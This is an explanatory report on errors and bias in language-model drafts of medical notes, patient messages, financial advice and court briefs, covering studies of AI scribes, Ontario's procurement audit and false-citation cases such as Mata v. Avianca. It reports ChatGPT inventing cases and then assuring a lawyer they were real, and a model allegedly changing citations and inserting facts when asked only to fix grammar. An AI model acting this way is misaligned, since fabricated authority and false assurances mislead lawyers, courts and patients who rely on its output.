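# Bias and harm from language models in medical, legal and financial writing, and how well checking reduces them

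## The documents, the errors and the checks

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of existing writing. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. Since ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, doctors, lawyers and financial advisers have used these programs for their paperwork. This paperwork matters because people act on it. A nurse gives the dose on the discharge summary, a judge reads the cases in a brief, and a saver may move a pension because of a program's answer. Most of the text is fluent and much of it is right, but some is false, some leaves out something the reader needs, and some treats people differently because of their sex, race or dialect. Hospitals, law firms and banks therefore check drafts before using them.

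### What models now write

In medicine the best-known tool is the ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the medical note from it. Other tools draft care plans, referral letters, replies to patients' online messages, and discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay for the patient and the next doctor. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 American physicians. Of those who answered the question about specific tools, 30% used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. The share was 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes and 19%, about double the 2024 figure, for draft replies to patients. The association's headline figure of 81% includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offered; 72% had at least one in use. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical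 AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, a vendor's survey, has higher figures, with 44% of doctors using scribes and 34% using AI to draft emails to patients or referral letters.

Lawyers use models for research memos, contracts, letters and briefs (written arguments filed with a court). Among legal professionals who already use generative AI (software that produces new text or images on request), 80% use it for research and 59% to draft briefs or memos, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026). Across the legal, tax, risk and government offices in the same survey, 40% of respondents said their organisation used it, up from 22% a year earlier. The State Bar of Texas (2026) reports that use among the state's attorneys rose from 30% in 2024 to 62%. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used the leading specialist legal product. Bloomberg Law's *83% of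 Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. The figures from 40% to 83% conflict less than they seem to, because an organisation's adoption differs from a lawyer's own use, and surveys about AI probably attract people who use it.

Finance has more kinds of document, and the data on AI use is less complete. Fidelity Adviser Solutions (2026), a British platform for financial advisers, reports that 48% of advisers say their firm is using or implementing AI for meeting notes. For suitability work, which includes the report telling a client why a recommendation fits, the share rose from 11% to 40% in a year. The share was 62% at firms with six or more advisers and 24% at smaller ones. Older figures already look out of date. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, surveyed advice firms in spring 2025, and 14% of small firms and 52% of large ones said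 they would use AI in their advice processes. The FCA (2026) also found that 13% of wealth managers were using AI tools, based on data of about the same age, and warned that a survey today would probably give a higher figure.

When the US brokerage Edward Jones asked advisers what they used AI for, 53% named routine client emails and follow-ups (PLANADVISER, 2026). FINRA, which oversees American broker-dealers, lists summarizing long texts and extracting facts from them as its members' top use. Worldwide, 75% of traditional financial institutions and 69% of financial technology firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) had adopted generative AI. Participation in that survey was voluntary, and its adoption figures cover far more than writing.

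AI-written text is harder to count in securities analysts' reports, which investors read for forecasts and recommendations, because it carries no label. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran a detector on 32,516 reports from 2023 and 2024 and found AI-written material in 105, about 0.3%. The researchers were more concerned with avoiding false positives than with catching every case, so the true share was probably higher, and the data are now old. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) offers weak statistical evidence of later growth. Reports written with FactSet, a financial data platform, read more like machine text after FactSet added AI features. Consultancies also draft reports with these tools, but comparable counts are hard to find.

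Some members of the public also ask a model instead of a professional. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, from April 2026, 16% of 5,026 British consumers used AI for at least one personal finance task. Most of them wanted information summarised or explained, but 61% also asked what they should do. Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, reports a Gallup poll in which about one in five people who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI. The figure covers only people who sought advice, not all Americans as the title suggests.

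### Why false text reads well

A false sentence from a language model looks like a true one because the same process produces both. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the falsehoods to two stages of training.

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains the model on a vast collection of text so that it gives high probability to similar writing. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns. But if a stranger's birthday appears in the collection only once, or never, no pattern in the rest of the text helps the model tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

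Kalai and colleagues make the point exact by linking two tasks. One is writing valid statements. The other is sorting: given a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, say which is which. Any language model can serve as a sorter, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly, and the bound is roughly:

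rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in sorting

The full version subtracts two corrections. One is small when there are far more possible wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. As a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern, a freshly pretrained model should get wrong at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true.

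Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored discourages this. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than a blank scores. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests therefore reward bluffs, which Kalai and colleagues describe as "often overconfident and specific".

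Asking a language model for a citation, a dose or a figure invites errors. A case citation has a fixed form: two parties, a volume, a series of law reports, a page and a year. The model learns this form from thousands of examples, but the details of a particular case may have appeared in its training data once or not at all. It can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation that matches no real case. The same can happen with a drug dose, which has a number, a unit and a frequency, or with a company's quarterly margin. Asking for "three cases that support this argument" also discourages the reply that there are only two.

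Retrieval helps by searching a collection of documents for passages that a model then uses to write or to check. But the search can return the wrong passage, and a model can depart from a passage even when it is in the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes that such departures happen because models learn to expect pairings that are common in the training text, and can produce a familiar pairing even when the prompt supports a rarer one. The user can also introduce the error, as when a lawyer unknowingly asks for authority on a rule that does not exist. In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) test models in health, finance and law with questions that open with a confident falsehood ("As we know..."). They count a reply as correct only if it would leave a reader knowing that the premise was false.

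In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort these causes into faults in data, training and generation, and argue that a gap left at one stage can combine with an unlucky choice of words at another.

### Four kinds of error

A hallucination is content that a model states as fact although it is false or the source material does not support it. Suppose a visit note reads "no known drug allergies" when nobody in the consultation mentioned allergies. Even though the patient may have none, the line is a hallucination, because the doctor who reads it will think somebody asked. Szelestey and colleagues distinguish support from the source from "factuality", which they define as agreement with established knowledge. This distinction helps in choosing a check, since a reviewer can catch the allergy line with a recording of the visit but not with a medical textbook. One type of hallucination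 is the fabricated authority, a cited case, statute, quotation or study that does not exist. This error made the New York case Mata v. Avianca notorious in 2023.

An omission is information in the source that the reader needs but the generated text leaves out. For example, a patient tells her surgeon that she stopped taking her blood thinner last week. The summary accurately lists her operation, wound care and next appointment but doesn't mention the blood thinner.

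A distortion misstates a real fact. For example, a company's revenue fell 4% from the year before, but the summary for investors gives this as a fall from the previous quarter. Strictly, this is a kind of hallucination, since the source does not support the sentence. It deserves separate mention because it passes a careless check, since the company and the report both exist and the 4% figure is in the report.

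Biased treatment means describing or advising people differently when no relevant difference in their situations explains it. For example, a model might tell Peter about share funds and Petra about savings accounts when both have the same age, income and goals and ask the same question. Every statement in both answers may be true, so a reader can't detect the bias from one answer alone. Researchers look for it with a counterfactual test, in which they change only a personal attribute, such as sex or race, and compare the model's outputs. About two-thirds of the financial industry respondents to a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey do not monitor their AI systems for bias.

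These categories don't indicate how serious an error is. A note that gets a patient's hobby wrong contains a hallucination, but the mistake won't harm anyone. The errors to worry about in clinical text, such as the missing blood thinner, are misdiagnosis-relevant errors, meaning they could change a diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrects them.

### From a wrong word to an injury

Harm occurs when a model writes an error, the check misses it, someone relies on it, and loss or injury follows. Suppose a patient takes methotrexate for arthritis once a week, the normal schedule, but a model writes "daily" in the draft discharge summary. The hospital doctor signs it without noticing, and the family doctor copies the schedule into a new prescription. The patient takes seven times the intended amount and falls seriously ill. A pharmacist who queried the prescription would still have prevented the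 injury.

In law, the harm may be a lost motion, a fine, or a bill for the hours the other side spent looking for a case that doesn't exist. In finance, the harm is mostly lost money, which is hard to trace to bad advice because good advice can also lead to a loss.

People vary in how readily they take the third step. The FCA found that British consumers who had used AI while choosing a financial product mostly checked its advice against other information, and that between 14% and 25%, depending on the product, followed its suggestion. Health may be different, since 38% of British users who ask such tools for health advice believe the information is always accurate, according to Deloitte. People can also misjudge their rights if the fourth step happens. Only 40% of the FCA's respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress after acting on a general chatbot's investment advice.

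Most studies, including Ontario's tests of ambient scribes, measure the first step or the second, for practical reasons. A researcher can collect a few hundred drafts and mark them in a month. Studying reliance means watching what readers do with the text, and studying injury means following enough patients or clients for long enough to catch rare events. Those people must also be compared with people whose documents a human wrote, since humans also write "daily" for "weekly". *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, describes a similar chain from a model's performance to a patient's outcome and warns that evidence at one link does not establish the next. Of the review's 17 core studies, eight reported on whether the combined work of human and machine ran as intended, and none properly assessed whether benefits and errors fell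 evenly across groups. An error rate in drafts therefore sets an upper limit on the harm those errors could do, and the actual harm may be far below it.

### Three kinds of check

A verification layer is any step meant to find errors in a model's draft before the draft is used. Software, a model or a person can carry it out.

One kind of check compares the draft with a source, such as the recording of the visit, a database of court decisions or a company's accounts. It usually splits the draft into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. "She takes methotrexate weekly and has no allergies" contains two. For each claim, the system retrieves relevant passages from the source, and a model or program called a verifier judges whether they support the claim. This can expose hallucinations and distortions but not omissions, because a missing sentence yields no claim to check. To find omissions,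 a check has to start from the source and look for its facts in the draft, and someone must decide which of the missing facts mattered.

Another kind of check has a model review the draft. The reviewer may be a second model or the same one with new instructions. In a proofreading loop, the system checks a draft, rewrites what it flags and checks again until it flags nothing more or reaches a set limit. This is cheap and fast, but a reviewer trained on similar text may miss the same errors the writer makes, such as a false citation that looks plausible. Szelestey and colleagues use a model as judge in their test but add human review, noting doubts about such judges in expert subjects and on long answers.

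The last kind of check is a person, such as the doctor who signs the note, the partner who reads the brief or the adviser who sends the letter. A person can bring knowledge that no source document contains. But people also tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias, and a long day or a run of good drafts encourages this. Automation bias also makes it hard to judge drafts by how much doctors edit them. Wang and Wang point out that a low edit rate could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that the doctors are skimming.

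Two numbers describe how well any of these checks works. Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags, and precision is the share of flagged passages that are real errors. Suppose a batch of notes contains 20 errors, and a check flags 25 passages, of which 15 are real errors. Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Five errors reach the reader, and the doctor has spent time on ten false alarms. A check that flagged every line would have perfect recall, but the doctor would have to review the whole note, just as they would without the check.

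Recall also counts all errors equally, so a figure of 75% doesn't show whether the five missed errors were misspelt street names or wrong doses. It is harder to measure than precision, which a clinic can calculate from the flags its doctors accept or dismiss, provided they judge them carefully. To measure recall, someone has to compare the full notes with the source to find the errors that nobody flagged.

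## Errors in medical notes and patient messages

Researchers need something to compare a medical note with in order to count its errors. Much of the evidence on clinical drafts comes from studies of ambient scribes, because these tools record the consultation and researchers can check the note against the recording.

### How a scribe turns speech into a note

A speech-recognition program turns the scribe's recording into a transcript. A language model then summarises the transcript and arranges it under the headings of a medical note, which the doctor reviews. Note Buddy, which Singapore General Hospital built for its own clinics, works this way. According to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Note Buddy identifies the speaker and language of each word, since one conversation may mix English, Mandarin and Malay, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the note from the result.

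Errors can enter at every stage. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected hundreds of them in *One note in three* by running 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. The consultations were acted or scripted, so no real patient was at risk.

Some errors occur because the recording is incomplete or unclear. For example, a doctor may look at a rash without describing it aloud, or a patient may mumble. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so the invented allergy could have led them to withhold it. When another patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C recorded it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

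Software can get a word wrong in the transcript or attribute it to the wrong speaker. Scribe C turned Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, into cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The names sound alike, so speech recognition probably caused the error, though the language model could also have caused it. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, a doctor's remark about a drug's side effects appeared in the note as the patient's (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). Transcription errors may affect some groups of speakers more than others, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

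The summary can omit small words that change an instruction's meaning. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. Scribe B wrote "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. Another doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as prescriptions. A third proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but Scribe A recorded the thumb splint as fitted.

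Finally, the headings of a structured note can change what a statement means. Scribes B and C together recorded physical examinations for ten telephone consultations, in which the doctor could not have examined anyone. The recorded findings were symptoms that patients had described, but a later reader would think a doctor had observed them. In 22 consultations, Scribe A left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated, such as gastroenteritis, but kept the advice that followed from it. This happened with both note templates the researchers tried, so the product's format is a likely cause.

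Scribe A received finished transcripts, while the other two worked from audio. About 21% of Scribe A's notes still contained an error after checking, compared with 40% and 42% for the others. This is consistent with speech recognition adding errors, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products because they also differ in other ways.

### Ontario's tests of 20 scribes

Doctors in Ontario can buy AI scribes from a list of vendors approved by Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) reports how the approved products did in the agency's tests. Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then judged whether the resulting notes were accurate and complete.

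All 20 approved products made errors. Nine invented content that was not in the recordings, including referrals for therapy, blood tests and the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both.

These results had little effect on which vendors were approved. Accuracy accounted for 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario accounted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still qualified. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

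Two recordings are too few to show how often the products make errors in ordinary use. Because every product was tested on the same conversations, one hard-to-hear drug name could account for all 12 drug errors. The test may also have made the products look more accurate than they are. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario pointed out that vendors could have processed a recording several times before submitting a note.

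Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, objected that the errors arose while the province was choosing between products. "That's not actually in operational use with doctors," he said, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He also said practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to the broadcaster CHCH. JMIR reported that physicians, too, complained that the audit ignored their review of the notes. It also reported that Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, noted that the tests dated from 2024.

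The tests assessed drafts that nobody used to treat patients, as Crawford points out, but Ontario later approved the products that made these errors. The tests did not measure how many of the errors a doctor would have caught, and the province did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

### How often drafts contain errors

Reported hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study such summaries. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and how they counted it.

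Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They generated 450 notes from mock consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and other settings, and had 50 doctors compare the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. In the Davis pilot, volunteer doctors judged drafts from their own clinics. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits and had two trainee emergency doctors check each summary.

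| Study | Text | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes on mock consultations (published 2025) | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | Clinic notes by an unnamed commercial scribe (July–August 2024) | 11.5% of 356 notes | 18% of 356 notes |
| Williams and colleagues | Emergency summaries by GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 42% of 100 summaries | 47% of 100 summaries |

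The rates in the top row look small because they are shares of sentences. There were 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, or about four for every ten notes, and each note omitted nearly four relevant sentences on average. The two percentages also have different denominators, but *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), for example, mistakenly presents both as findings about the roughly 13,000 note sentences.

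The doctors rated 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) as major, the study's term for errors relevant to misdiagnosis. Of these 84, 25 came from just one of the 18 experiments, in which the model had to extract facts from the transcript before writing the note. In another experiment, Asgari and colleagues rewrote the instructions and cut major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10. Changing the prompt may therefore raise or lower a hospital's error rate even if the model stays the same.

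In the Davis pilot, 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%) contained a potentially serious error. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Doctors found these errors while reviewing the drafts and rated the harm they could cause if left uncorrected, so the 5.3% rate doesn't measure how many errors stayed in patients' records. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes in the two-month pilot, about 400 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error.

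That estimate is rough. Most of the doctors rated fewer notes than the organisers had asked for, typically from memory about four hours after the visit, so they may well have missed errors. A pilot in Hawaii also relied on clinicians' own ratings. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, report that clinicians rated the accuracy of 86.6% of 494 notes favourably. The notes were written by Abridge, a commercial scribe, in the winter of 2024–25.

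The emergency summaries have the highest rates, but part of their hallucination rate comes from the use of records with identifying details blanked out. The most common hallucination, with 15 cases, was GPT-4 filling in a blank. It also invented follow-up appointments, including visits to rheumatology and neurology. A senior doctor scored every error for potential harm from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, GPT-4 filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models can do better. In the same study, 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, compared with 10% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

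Newer products still make mistakes. Fox and colleagues collected their 565 notes in June and August 2026 and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of them. The share falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded. A link to the patient's record might have prevented some of these inventions. AI models first searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements.

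The researchers also tested how much the result depended on the strictness of the review. They had the same model judge 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes under two sets of instructions. When told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, the model confirmed at least one error in 27.8% of the notes. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed at least one in 96.5%. Two clinicians who checked samples without knowing the models' verdicts upheld nearly all of the verified errors, but they also judged every rejected error they saw to be genuine. The 31.3% is therefore probably low by a practising doctor's standards. Comparing this study with those in the table also can't show a trend, because a change of reviewer could affect the error rate more than two years of progress.

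Doctors also make errors in their own notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, audited 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the same mock consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one.

An AI scribe's error rate alone doesn't show whether a clinic would be safer without it, and direct comparisons of scribes with doctors conflict. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83) but higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). In a larger test that Fox and colleagues cite, 30 raters who did not know who had written each note preferred human notes to those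 of 11 AI scribes on every measure.

### When "moderate" and "severe" change places

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors usually monitor a moderate case with regular heart scans. In a severe case, especially one with symptoms, they consider replacing the valve. A summary that confuses "moderate" with "severe" can therefore point towards a different treatment.

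*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an AI summary gave the wrong severity. In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego tested a tool from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, that used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to summarise patients' earlier notes. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the error. According to its discussion, the tool wrote "severe" instead of "moderate". But according to the physician's own comment, which the paper quotes, the cardiology note had "severe" and the summary had "moderate". The comment is probably more reliable because it is closer to the event.

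Suppose the comment is right and the patient later comes to an emergency department after fainting, which can be a warning sign in severe aortic stenosis. A doctor who knew the narrowing was severe would probably call a cardiologist promptly, but one who read "moderate" might look for another cause and send the patient home with a routine appointment. If the narrowing were moderate but recorded as severe, the patient might face needless worry and a specialist referral, or a delay to an unrelated operation while an anaesthetist investigated the heart. This second mistake is easier to recover from, because cardiologists would normally look at the scans before replacing a valve.

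The physician also commented that the cardiology note had reviewed earlier heart scans, which the summary did not seem to mention. This omission made the wrong word harder to spot, because the scans could have alerted a reader to it.

### Why omissions may be the larger danger

In the San Diego comments, physicians complained of missing information 46 times and of hallucinated or erroneous information five times. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised. Other information was missing because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so it left some notes from long records out of the model's input. Current models can take in far more text at once.

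In the sentence-by-sentence study, doctors rated 17% of omissions as major, compared with 44% of hallucinations. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. In the Davis pilot, there were slightly more potentially serious hallucinations (nine) than potentially serious omissions (seven), although doctors who rely on memory may be worse at noticing what is missing.

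A doctor can see a false statement in a note and delete it. An omission is harder to catch because, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* explains, the doctor has to remember the visit and reconstruct the missing detail, which is the work that the scribe was supposed to save. The doctor who held the consultation may be able to do this, but a colleague who opens the record six months later can't, because they weren't there. If the note doesn't mention that the patient has been losing weight, the colleague has no reason to ask about it.

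AI checkers also have trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues gave them pairs of notes that were identical except for one deliberate flaw, and recorded how often the flawed note got the lower score. The rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered text, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing (0.5 is chance). This gap may be smaller for people, since physicians in an earlier experiment caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

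A note that repeated everything in the consultation would make a symptom such as weight loss hard to find among remarks about parking, and doctors leave things out of their own notes for good reasons. This is partly why audits differ so much in their findings on omissions, which make up 54% to 86% of the errors in the published human audits that Fox and colleagues compare, but only 23% in their own stricter count.

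### Messages to patients

Patients who receive AI-drafted replies to their online messages usually have no medical training, and may act on a reply without speaking to a doctor. A clinician must normally approve a draft before it is sent, and many drafts are never used. Wang and Wang cite a five-week pilot in which clinicians used the AI's draft for 20% of their replies, and a longer pilot in which they used it for 38%. An unused draft can't mislead a patient, but these figures don't show whether clinicians rejected the rest because of errors or tone, or because they found it quicker to write their own.

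The time savings were small. In the longer pilot, support staff saved 23 seconds per message and clinicians saved three. Wang and Wang report results on use, workload and time from the two pilots, but not how many errors the drafts contained or how many reached patients.

Documents that patients take home carry a similar risk. In some of the emergency summaries, GPT-4 invented advice about when to return to hospital. Such advice is often sensible in general but may not suit the patient, and the doctor who signs the summary may never have given it. Wang and Wang also cite a Japanese hospital that found errors in 9 of 11 AI-drafted discharge summaries from its rehabilitation service. Therapists had to verify the summaries before use.

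### Evidence of actual injury

Wrong drugs, invented allergies and missing diagnoses could plausibly injure patients, but none of the five main studies of errors in notes and summaries confirmed an injury. Their designs made it unlikely that they would. Two used mock consultations, and the experiment on emergency summaries used old records. In the Davis study, doctors rated what could happen if an error went uncorrected, and in the San Diego study, physicians worked in a test environment.

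In a review cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, only one of 30 studies of medical summarisation analysed the risks to patients. Wang and Wang say a hospital should suspend its system if a false statement about the wrong patient reaches a signed discharge summary, but their example is hypothetical.

In a randomised trial that Wang and Wang cite, hospital teams received AI-assisted feedback on their treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Compliance with the recommended steps rose from 70.1% to 82.9%, but the researchers detected no change in intensive-care admissions or deaths within 30 days.

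Scribes and summaries may have injured patients even though this research contains no confirmed injuries. Such cases are more likely to appear in hospital incident reports, malpractice claims and coroners' inquests than in counts of errors in drafts. An investigator would have to trace the injury back through the signed note to an error by the software, which is harder if the recording of the visit has been deleted. In the Hawaii pilot, Abridge deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so an investigator who arrived months later could not have checked the signed note against them.

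## False citations and quotations in court documents

Errors in court documents are easier to trace than errors in medical notes. A brief stays in the court's file, anyone can look up the decisions it cites, and a judge who finds an error often explains in writing what happened. But court files contain only the errors that nobody caught before filing, so they can't be used to count how many errors lawyers removed from their drafts.

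### Three ways to get a citation wrong

American lawyers support legal points by citing earlier decisions, because courts largely follow precedent. Sometimes the cited case doesn't exist. Mike Sethi, an immigration lawyer in California, filed a brief for three asylum seekers that relied on "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742", a nonexistent case with a citation that looks correct. The brief led the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to discipline Sethi and a colleague in its order *LNU v. Blanche* (2026).

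Sometimes the case is real but the quotation is invented. A lawyer in a divorce appeal quoted *Simons v. Simons*, a 2022 Nebraska Supreme Court decision, as saying that a party "cannot be expected to defend against a theory not disclosed in the pleadings". In March 2026, the court reported in *Prososki v. Regan* that this plausible-sounding quotation was not in *Simons* and did not seem to be anywhere else in the state's case law.

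A lawyer can also distort a real case by citing it for a point it doesn't support. Sethi's reply brief cited Singh v. Gonzales for the rule that minor translation errors should not make an asylum seeker seem dishonest, but Singh concerned a request to reopen an immigration case after the deadline.

A clerk can detect an invented case by looking up its citation in a legal database, and an invented quotation by searching the text of the decision, but someone has to read a real case to detect that it has been misused. The Ninth Circuit judges thought misused cases might be more dangerous to the profession in the long run than the more notorious invented ones, because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss the misuse. Some misuse is also hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning.

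One citation can combine all three errors. The Nebraska brief relied five times on a 2019 case called Kennedy v. Kennedy. A case of that name and year exists, but it has a different citation, doesn't contain the quoted passage, and doesn't discuss parenting time, the issue the lawyer cited it for.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued Avianca in 2022, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

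Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine". Judge Kevin Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) records Schwartz's prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy paused the deadline, and it gave general explanations and the conclusion he wanted, but cited no cases. He then told it to "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT made up cases in response to these prompts, which were worded as if such cases existed.

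Schwartz had no licence to appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years. He read the document for style but did not look up any of the cases.

Two weeks after Peter LoDuca submitted a filing against Avianca, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases it cited. Judge Castel's court also searched without success and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One came from an invented decision, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which begins as a claim over a man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Varghese cites several cases that do not exist, and another invented decision cites itself as precedent.

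Schwartz had asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two leading legal databases. It gave a similar answer when he asked whether the other cases were fake. These answers were useless as a check because the same model had invented the cases. Schwartz once searched for the full text of Varghese himself, and admitted at the hearing that he "couldn't find it".

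He also gave two accounts of the exchange with ChatGPT. In May he cited it as assurance that the cases were reliable. In June he said he had already suspected that Varghese was false, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the change as evidence of bad faith.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up soon after Avianca questioned the cases in March.

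It is less clear whether the false cases harmed Mata. Above the Law's *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court* (2023) reported that the court dismissed his claim. But before Schwartz used ChatGPT, Avianca had already argued that Mata sued too late, so proper research might not have saved the claim.

### How false citations still get through

Schwartz said he did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases. Few lawyers could say that now, but false citations can reach a brief even if nobody asks a chatbot for cases.

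In one Oregon appeal, a lawyer's office had a policy against using AI for research or drafting but used it to outline the arguments. His staff found little support for the outline in legal databases, so they tried ordinary search engines. They found what looked like legitimate legal analysis and copied its citations into the brief, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*.

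In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, a 2026 decision, the federal appeals court in Chicago found 24 false or unattributable quotations in an immigration brief, and at least seven cases that were mislabelled or did not exist. The brief also described the client's children as settled in local schools, when all of them were over 25. Abdullah Salah, the Illinois lawyer who filed it, had paid another lawyer, Farah Chalisa, to write it. Chalisa said she had used ChatGPT only to correct grammar and style, and that it had changed her citations and inserted facts without being asked. The judges didn't find her explanation fully satisfying. Salah read neither the original brief nor the corrected version before filing them.

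Sethi's firm also said it prohibited AI. Unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments, and Sethi and his colleague William Rounds told the court that they did not normally vet the graduates' citations. A ban on AI can't protect a firm whose lawyers don't read the cited cases, because they can't tell whether anyone has broken the ban. The judges quoted Noland v. Land of the Free, a 2025 California ruling, on a lawyer's duty to read every authority in a filing.

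### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court and tribunal decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly false citations. Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Vaquill (2026), a vendor that checked the database on 12 October 2026, reports that it listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October, 1,492 (68%) of them from the United States.

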